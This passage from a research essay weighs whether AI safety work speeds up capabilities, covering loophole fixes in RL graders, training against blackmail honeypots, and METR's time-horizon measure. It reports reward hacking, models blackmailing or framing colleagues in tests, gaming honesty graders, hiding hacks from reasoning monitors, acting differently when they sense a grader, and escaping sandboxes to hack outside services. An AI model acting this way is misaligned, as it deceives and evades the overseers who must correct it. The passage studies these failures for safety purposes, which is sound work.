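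These experiments all used fairly small models and ordinary training tasks. None compares a leading company's model before and after the company closed a loophole that safety researchers had found, so the effect on capability in that case is still an extrapolation.

### Three things to do with a discovered hack

A developer who finds a hack can repair the grader so that it no longer rewards cheating. Another option is to leave the grader alone and filter out cheating attempts before calculating the average. The developer can also penalize cheating, for instance by giving each detected cheat a score of −1. The table shows the advantages in the round of eight.

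| Attempt | Loophole open | Grader repaired | Cheats filtered out | Cheats scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution (2) | +0.375 | +0.75 | +0.60 | +1.125 |
| Cheat (3) | +0.375 | −0.25 | none | −0.875 |
| Honest failure (3) | −0.625 | −0.25 | −0.40 | +0.125 |
| One cheat, if it alone escapes | +0.375 | +0.625 | +0.50 | +0.875 |

As the last row shows, all three fixes share a weakness. If a fix catches only two of the three cheats, the third earns a larger advantage than it did when all three were rewarded. The advantage is largest with the penalty, which lowers the average reward that the undetected cheat is compared against. An incomplete fix can therefore train a model to cheat in ways the developer doesn't detect.

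A repair works well when the loophole is simple. Liu and colleagues deleted the future version history from each sandbox and blocked internet access. A model that had cheated 19 times in 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with the default settings did not cheat at all after these changes. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, describes another simple loophole. During RL, an agent learned to fill its outputs with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model grading them. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

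Even simple fixes can fail unnoticed. In *Arctic-SWE*, the step that deletes the history could fail without stopping the run, and the team once discovered only after 240 updates that the history was still there. They now check that it has been deleted.

Harder repairs tend to reject correct work. One public task asked for a missing option to appear in a program's help text, but its test also required a certain function to return the text instead of printing it, so a correct fix scored 0. If a repair in the round of eight wrongly fails one of the two honest solutions, that solution's advantage becomes −0.125 and training discourages it. If the repair fails both, the round provides no training signal. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had this difficulty when they added tests to a collection of competition problems. When a program labelled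 correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. They kept 2,723 of the 12,275 problems they started with.

Companies increasingly use language models to write such repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested how well this works. Of the new tests that a model wrote to block known exploits, 62% rejected the official fix. A second model judged whether each test would block its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its positive judgments by running the code, and 30 were wrong. The second model also reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. Results were much better when Rajan kept a test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong fix it was meant to block failed it. This method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

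The audit also shows that the quality of a repair depends on how good the search for loopholes was. In 22% of 49 benchmark tasks, an older model found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. A newer model found one in 58%. An environment that seems sound when tested with one model can therefore still have many loopholes that a newer model would find.

Filtering avoids the risk of writing a bad test, but developers need a way to recognize cheating. Supervised fine-tuning on attempts that passed the tests still trains the model on any successful cheats. Rajan examined 873 such attempts from the training data of an open coding agent, and a model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. In a second public data set, the figure was 5.4%. One of these wrong fixes detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned stored answers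 from a table. No person checked the labels, and the rate for the first data set ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' reviews.

Language models are good at spotting blatant cheating, as Gabor and colleagues found with EvilGenie, but they may struggle to spot subtler errors by models as strong as themselves. In a side experiment, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. Given one of each, it ranked the correct program higher about 89% of the time when the small models had written the programs and 62% when it had written them itself, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sets contained different programs, so the comparison is rough.

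*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes so that it can detect hacks without a judge. For example, the sandbox might hold a hidden solution file and record whether the model opens it. This detects the planted hacks with certainty, but not any others the model discovers.

Filtering can also remove useful training data, especially if the developer discards whole tasks instead of single attempts. The 4,889 tasks that gave *Arctic-SWE* its gain had passed the usual check on their tests, but a language model had then rejected them as too loosely tested.

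A penalty is the only one of the three that still trains the model when no attempt solves the problem. With three cheats at −1 and five honest failures at 0, each failure has an advantage of +0.375. The model learns to fail without cheating, which changes its propensity to cheat but doesn't improve its programming. But a penalty also magnifies the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags one of the two honest solutions in the round of eight, that solution gets −0.625 while each honest failure gets +0.375, so training favors failing over a correct solution. If the penalty is based on the model's written reasoning, the model may also learn to stop writing about its cheating.

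*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers a compromise in which people or a trusted checker audit some of the attempts and the trainer uses the results to correct each update. The paper derives conditions under which this both reduces hacking and increases correct answers. It confirms both effects in contextual bandits, which are simplified problems where each attempt is a single choice. These results don't show whether a company could audit enough long programming attempts to satisfy the conditions.

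### Why environment buyers care

People at AI companies and environment start-ups consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking is the most important mark of quality in an environment for capability training. One researcher called it "the minimum" and gave the version-history trick as an example of what can go wrong. A start-up founder said that checking for hacks takes many iterations. Reward hacking was still the top concern even though, according to Barber and Denain, models had become better at not cheating over the previous year.

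Most interviewees who discussed prices said one task costs between $200 and $2,000, with rare and complex programming tasks reaching $20,000. A copy of a website might cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four or five times as much. Buyers mainly want training material, and an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

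Computing costs help explain why these buyers pay for quality. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that a company will soon spend $480 on computing each time it uses a single task in a training run, or $2,400 over five runs. The estimate assumes 64 attempts per run, each using 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text), at $15 per million tokens. Erdil and colleagues argue that at those prices it makes no sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task that teaches the model badly. They work for Mechanize, which sells carefully made environments, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion. The $15 is also the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, and the company's own computing may well cost less.

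The argument holds even if the true figure is several times lower, because looking for loopholes is cheap. Rajan's check of the 873 training attempts cost about $46 in model fees, or roughly five cents each. Without such a check, a company could spend far more than that on training that teaches its model to cheat.

A safety researcher who reports a loophole, or a reliable way of finding loopholes, is therefore giving companies something they would otherwise pay for. But companies' own incentive to fix loopholes limits how much the researcher adds. If a hack makes scores jump over a weekend, the company will notice at once and close it with or without outside help. An outsider probably adds more to capabilities with a general method, such as testing every repair against the official fix, because it could improve thousands of tasks at once. The interviews don't show how much of this checking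 companies already do well.

### Hacks that leave scores intact

Companies have less reason to look for a hack that does no visible damage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes four small training environments with built-in flaws. Models could get a higher reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, overstating their confidence in their answers, copying text that an automatic metric favoured, or changing an unprotected score field.

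The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. In some cases their ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved while the exploit became more common, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The exploits carried over to other tasks to a limited extent, and other models learned them when trained on the first model's outputs. In several cases an exploit was harder to remove when a model had learned it through RL than when it had learned it by imitation.

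These results are evidence against a simple version of the dual-use argument, in which fixing any reward hack improves capability. In the round of eight, cheats compete with honest solutions for reinforcement. But a model that overstates its confidence may be solving just as many problems as before, so correcting the habit makes it more honest and perhaps more reliable without making it better at solving problems. Such fixes improve safety more relative to capability, and a company is less likely to have a commercial reason to make them.

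### Reward hacking and wider misalignment

Closing loopholes may also prevent worse behaviour than cheating on tests. The main evidence is Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues). The researchers gave a model information about several hacks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to that training, including through sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. This spread from one narrow kind of misbehaviour to many others is called *emergent misalignment*.

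As a baseline, Anthropic trained a model with a penalty for the hacks. Preventing the hacking countered the wider misalignment, as did more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", which means stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. Preventing the hacking also gives honest solutions more of the training signal, so here the same fix serves both a company's commercial interest and safety.

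Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. At UK AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built an open version, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four open models and programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one setup, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers about the hacks.

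Cheating was easy to reproduce. All four models learned it under most settings when the prompt described the hacks, and two learned it from the articles. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests, and the highest average in the version with the articles was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%. The largest open model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misalignment when the prompt described the hacks, and it did not learn to cheat from the articles.

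The comparison runs, which used the same training but with the loopholes closed, make the result even less clear. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model became significantly more misaligned than its comparison copy. The smaller Olmo model, which had the 12.8% average, is weaker evidence because its comparison copy also became more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the invented articles raised misalignment before any RL, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about reward hacking rather than doing it.

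An experiment with RL alone supports that suspicion. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without giving them articles or hints about the hacks. Both models discovered the hacks and cheated more in some unfamiliar environments, but they showed almost no other misalignment on Anthropic's six tests. But nearly all the training tasks were in software engineering, and the training may have been too short or too weak to change the models more deeply. The evidence better supports a narrower safety benefit, that closing a loophole keeps the model from learning to cheat through it.

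## What happens when a model is trained on misalignment tests

Closing a loophole changes how a company scores tasks it already uses for training. A company can also train on a misalignment test itself, by rewarding good behaviour on it or by having the model imitate examples of good behaviour. The score on that test will usually improve. This may be because the model behaves better, has become more capable, or has learned what this particular test rewards.

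### Telling the outcomes apart

The score on the trained test goes up under every one of these explanations, so the company can't use it to tell them apart. It also has to measure other things, and compare the results with those from a matched copy of the model trained on something else.

| What the company measures | Better behaviour | More capability | Only a better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in new scenarios much like the trained ones | Falls | May fall | Falls |
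| Misbehaviour in very different situations | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Success at programming, mathematics and research | Little change | Rises | Little change |

One training run can produce a mixture of these outcomes.

In February 2026, while training its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw a clear example of what the last column describes. The model kept gaming a reward intended to encourage honesty by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. A model can learn to exploit the grader in an honesty environment, as it can in any other environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another warning sign from the same run. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from an earlier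 copy of the model.

### Training against the blackmail test

Anthropic has also published the most detailed comparison of ways to train against a misalignment test. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop this.

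They measured misbehaviour with three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. It had finished pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text, before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that text could not have included the scenario.

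Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant ignored the bait. This helped surprisingly little. They got much better results when they gave the assistant writing the transcripts extra instructions, such as to act openly and within the rules, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant made the same good decisions but explained them more often.

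| Training material | Amount of text | Honeypot misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, bait ignored | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The training material in the last row is quite unlike the honeypots. A user describes a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and uses no tools. Yet a model trained on this material did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 28 times as much text designed to resemble them.

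The difference in behaviour also appeared in Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on near-copies therefore mostly improved the test score, while training on advice improved behaviour.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

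Training on advice that differed from the test helped little unless Claude first rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this last step of preparation, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. In another experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

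These comparisons measure misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, so they don't show whether the training affected capability. There is little reason to expect a large effect, because training content such as advice about a copyright dispute doesn't teach programming.

The effect of training material also depends on what the model has already learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different specification of how it should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A safety group that gives a company an environment therefore can't fully predict its effect by studying the environment alone.

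### Whether good behaviour survives later training

A company that improves a model's behaviour usually keeps training the model afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a small Claude model, training some of them on documents about the constitution, and then put them all through RL. The versions that behaved better before RL still behaved better after it. But the researchers chose environments that target harmlessness because these were the most likely to improve behaviour further, and other environments may reward harm.

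Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested that situation in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by training 11 chat models in three simulated settings. In the first, the model acts as a therapy chatbot for people with continuing problems such as substance abuse. In the second, it acts as a general chatbot advising people who are considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. In the third, it discusses politics.

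Another model scores each answer by predicting how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users are "gameable", meaning they like encouragement or agreement even when it is bad for them. The others prefer sound advice. An answer can also score well without doing harm, for instance by asking the user questions in the two advice settings. Eshuijs and colleagues rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 10 and subtracted the average for the other users from the average for gameable users. They used the largest gap during training to measure how far a model had learned to exploit gameable users.

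The table shows how this gap correlated with three properties of the models. On both benchmarks, a higher score means a safer model, so a score that is useful for predicting the gap should correlate negatively with it.

| Setting | Model size | Sycophancy benchmark | Discrimination benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | +0.31 | −0.64 |
| First-time risky actions | +0.81 | −0.87 | +0.57 |
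| Politics | +0.72 | −0.57 | +0.65 |

Larger models learned less harmful behaviour in the therapy setting and more in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the second setting more like the therapy setting. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. To get close to the therapy result, they also had to state the users' vulnerability outright and remove the differences in writing style that revealed which users were gameable. Larger models seem to be better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle cues.

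The paper's title attributes these effects to safety training, but the direct evidence for that is narrower. In the therapy setting, the researchers also trained two models with 7 billion parameters that had never had safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm, so safety training did protect models in that setting. Only the correlation with model size reversed across the settings, and size is a rough stand-in for the strength of safety training.

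Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether seven safety benchmarks from *Safetywashing*, the study that compared safety scores with capability, predicted harm. Five had no significant correlation with harm in any setting. The sycophancy benchmark, which measures how readily a model adopts the user's opinion, predicted harm well in one setting. The discrimination benchmark correlated significantly with harm in two settings, but in opposite directions. Models that scored as safer on it became less harmful as therapists and more harmful in political discussions. Seven benchmarks in three settings give 21 correlations, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance.

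Testing a model before training also did little to predict how training would change it. Three of the Qwen models started with no gap between the two kinds of user, yet one of them ended up more harmful than the smallest models in its family. A company therefore has to test a model again after training. The models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024, so these correlations may not hold for today's strongest models.

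### When the model recognizes the grader

All these comparisons rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models took fewer covert actions afterwards, but they also often recognized that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better because they knew it was a test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced alignment test results.

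This weakens the second row of the first table. If a model recognizes that a very different scenario is also a test, it may behave well there too, and the company will mistake a better score for better behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can do without considering any grader, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model can also behave perfectly when it believes that the grader wants good behaviour.

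Since an honest model and a reward-seeking one can act identically, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. Their method has three steps.

1. They write a large set of fake articles and papers in which the grader rewards one behaviour while the model's developer wants the opposite. A second set reverses the two preferences.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

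For a behaviour f, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader is believed to want f) − (rate of f when the developer is believed to want f).

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the developer's. Using two opposed copies also controls for the possibility that reading about any behaviour makes a model more likely to show it, because both sets of documents discuss the same behaviours.

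Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish without the tool. A copy from earlier in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

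If a company had trained the late copy in an honesty environment, the model could have scored well just by learning that graders in such situations reward honesty. It would then keep its promises wherever it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, largely regardless of what the developer wanted. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiment didn't include that further training, and the finished o3 had safety training that these copies lacked.

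The measure did respond as expected to a version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on a choice between two coding styles was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that a cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

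### Punishing what a model writes

Many reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and a grader can read it. One way to train on a misalignment test is to penalize any mention of cheating in that thinking, and this can work at first. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that light training of this kind produced agents that were both more capable and more aligned. This is one of the few direct signs of a capability gain from training against misbehaviour.

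Google later trained on a model's written reasoning by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to that reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved greatly.

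The solutions themselves got worse, as features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking increased in proportion to those features, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80.

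In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its hacks, but it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the extra hacking, which may have spread because the tasks had loopholes.

In such a case, the model still cheats, and people who read its reasoning to catch cheating will miss more of it. Anthropic tries to avoid training on reasoning for this reason, but it found that configuration errors had caused it to do so in a fraction of its runs.

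### How ordinary training teaches reward-seeking

Misalignment environments make up only part of a company's training. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's tendency to side with the grader generally grew over the capabilities run. They compared several pairs of authorities and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap between the grader and the other authorities widened, while the gaps between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

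*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest why this might happen. Suppose a company has enough computing power to reinforce 100 successful attempts. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 100 times. If they come from 100 different environments, that trick can be reinforced only once, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all of them. More varied environments therefore favour reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) sets out a more general theory that makes the same prediction when computing power is fixed.

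This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that variety in safety training improved behaviour, although the two seem to conflict. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to simple chat environments, and the model improved faster on the honeypots even though the tools were useless for the tasks. Variety favours any strategy that works in every environment, and both real concern for users and reward-seeking could do so if every grader rewarded good behaviour. The two strategies lead to different behaviour when a grader makes a mistake, because only the reward-seeking model will follow it.

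Faulty graders were common at Anthropic. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors, and returned them to use only after repairs. People had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept bad environments in use longer.

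Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, to see what such environments could do. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The 80 environments were all chosen for their flaws, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a normal training mix. It also fits the earlier evidence of emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Anthropic also reported that alignment training environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

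### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 after models under test broke into real outside systems. For several weeks, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for unreleased models. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By August 31, most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

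OpenAI's pause was shorter but broader, stopping RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the decision to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes a statement that OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

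The pauses are only indirect evidence about reward-seeking, because the companies were also worried about weak sandboxes and increasingly dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic suspects flawed training environments contributed to its incidents, but does not believe they were the only cause.

Evidence of misalignment led two leading companies to delay training, which slowed capabilities work, the opposite of the usual worry. Anthropic lost a month of changes to its environments during the April freeze. The repaired environments may make up some of the lost time, since they waste less training on cheating. Neither company has published an estimate of the net effect.

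### How a test stops measuring

Supplying a misalignment test as training material may make models more capable. It may also make the test less useful for detecting misalignment. A simple example shows how much information a company can lose this way.

Suppose half of the models that a company might release are seriously misaligned. A test flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 200 models, 20 misaligned and 90 sound ones pass, so a model that passes has an 18% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose the company trains every model on near-copies of the test, and the misaligned ones learn to pass as often as the sound ones but otherwise behave as before. The average score improves, but 90 of each kind now pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the same as an untested model.

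Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky for this reason. Keeping the exact test questions secret would not have prevented the problem, because the researchers trained on new scenarios that shared only the honeypots' structure. A licence that forbids training on the published questions but allows imitations would not prevent it either.

The experiments also suggest that a company often doesn't need to train on the test. Three million tokens of advice matched 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots and improved behaviour more widely, so Anthropic could have had a better model without training on its honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems. If a particular jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, it is sensible to train directly against it, because the only aim is to fix that weakness.

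A safety group can still help a company without handing over its test. It can report the kind of misbehaviour it found, let the company develop different training material, and then run the test again. But the test loses some of its value if the company keeps whichever version of the model scores best, because after enough rounds the company will have selected a model for its score, even without training on any test questions.

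Keeping a test secret can't solve the problem of reward-seeking, because a model that looks for signs of a grader may behave well even on a test that has never been used for training. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training. Apollo Research argues that tests of only the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. If the company also trains against those earlier checks, it will need new ones.

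## Whether publishing measurements speeds up what they measure

An evaluator that publishes a measure could speed up AI progress even if it keeps all its tasks secret so that companies can't train on them. AI companies may adopt the measure as a target, investors may see rising scores as a reason to spend more, and rivals may learn what is possible.

### Four premises

For a published measure to have this effect, four things must be true.

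1. People who develop or fund AI pay attention to the measure. Company roadmaps, investor presentations or sales contracts that cite it would be evidence.
2. They act on it by moving money, staff or training towards the measured skill. The best evidence would be a shift in spending soon after publication, with internal documents that give the measure as the reason.
3. They would not have done the same thing anyway at about the same time. Evidence on this has to come from what companies were already measuring and pursuing before publication.
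4. The extra effort makes models more capable and doesn't merely raise the score. If so, models should also improve at related work that the measure leaves out.

Even if all four hold, publication may do more good than harm, because governments and the public also learn how capable the models are.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes up most often in this debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by running the model on software and research tasks of known length and fitting a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

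In late 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main authors explains in a note for METR (2026) that the intervals were widening because the test was running out of tasks hard enough for new models. METR's home page now features a finding that research-related capabilities are "getting harder to measure". When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

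The measure is nevertheless famous. Witkin calls it a bellwether of AI progress in *Against the METR graph*, though he argues that its design isn't good enough for that role.

### Should anyone want companies to aim at it?

One participant in an online forum discussion found the time horizon very helpful for forecasting but considered it close to the worst thing for AI companies to optimize. A high score requires a model to act independently on long tasks. Many of the tasks resemble AI research, so progress on them could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The participant accepted that companies run similar tests internally, but worried that a famous public measure would encourage them to compete on it.

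The METR note partly supports this worry. It says that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A company deciding what to train next would want much the same list. The note also says that anything a computer can grade can become an RL environment, so a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world ability has to be more realistic than the companies' own training. An evaluator who builds such a benchmark also shows companies what better training tasks look like.

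A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that the work was still well worth doing because companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and openly aim for it, whereas most of the public doesn't know that it might be possible within a few years. The researcher argued that publishing the trend tells policymakers what the companies already think and helps companies write safety policies.

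The researcher also said that if the main effect were to draw investment into self-improvement, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company roadmaps would set goals such as 16 hours by the second quarter. Chipmakers probably did speed up Moore's law by planning around the next generation of chips, but the researcher thought this would be much harder with time horizons. One likely reason is that a company can't easily plan for 16 hours when the error bars for its current model run from under two hours to over twenty.

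This is a good argument against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. If a company moved a few per cent of its budget from chatbots to agents because of the graph, the change might leave none of those signs. The researcher also said that more agentic models had misbehaved somewhat less than expected. That seems less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into real companies' systems.

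METR also made design choices that discourage competition. It doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour the models on its graph by company, and its paper discusses the risks. It also keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the test. These choices probably help only a little, because anyone who follows AI knows which company makes Claude. The researcher considered stronger measures, such as publishing less often or deliberately making a worse benchmark, but found none appealing for now.

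Another participant, writing as an employee of a leading AI company, thought outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks. Companies with hundreds of millions of users know that most of those users have never heard of these scores. The employee said the company does care about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, but not because of METR's benchmark.

If that is right, the third premise is false for this company, because it would pursue the same skills without METR. But one employee may not know what persuaded the company's executives or investors. The point about ordinary users is also weak evidence about business customers, who have more reason to compare models before signing a contract.

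### What the companies' own statements show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses task lengths to describe the company's progress. It reports that Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. It adds that if the trend holds, in 2027 models could do tasks that take a person weeks. This supports the first premise, since a company is describing its progress in a way that might impress investors. But the 2027 claim is a forecast, and none of this shows that Anthropic changed its plans to reach those lengths.

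Comparisons of progress before and after METR published the measure in the spring of 2025 also give conflicting results. According to the METR note, time horizons grew about sixfold in the next nine months, which suggests an acceleration, since the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months would have produced about 2.6-fold growth. Anthropic's figures suggest a slowdown, from about 22-fold growth in the year before publication to eightfold in the year after. Neither comparison can isolate METR's influence, because companies were also expanding reinforcement learning throughout this period.

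*How to game the METR plot* explains how easily a company could train models to do well on METR's measure. METR's documentation describes the tasks in its wider collection. The graph used only 14 tasks that take people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, so solving one more raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. A company could generate similar tasks or buy them from suppliers such as Mercor and Surge. Most of the tasks in that range involve machine-learning engineering or exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers, and OpenAI has said that it trains its Codex coding models in these skills.

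The post suggests that companies probably do this for reasons other than to score higher on METR's graph. Customers value programming and security skills, so OpenAI's statement is what one would expect if METR had no influence.

There is better evidence that companies measure these abilities themselves. Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores and keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's February risk report, mentions internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use the models. A company with this much internal information has little need for an outsider's graph to find where its models are weak. However, Anthropic's version of the index shows that public measurement methods can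 become internal tools.

The fourth premise is also uncertain. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen, so progress on software tasks doesn't carry over evenly to other work. The newsletter Understanding AI predicts a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about, since tasks lasting weeks often involve other people and changing goals. A company that aimed narrowly at the time horizon might gain little besides a higher score. That would waste its money and make the public measure less informative, but it wouldn't speed up AI much.

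The evidence suggests that METR's time-horizon measure has had a small effect on the pace of AI progress. Companies notice it and sometimes use similar figures in public, but they had strong reasons to want the abilities it measures before METR created it.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

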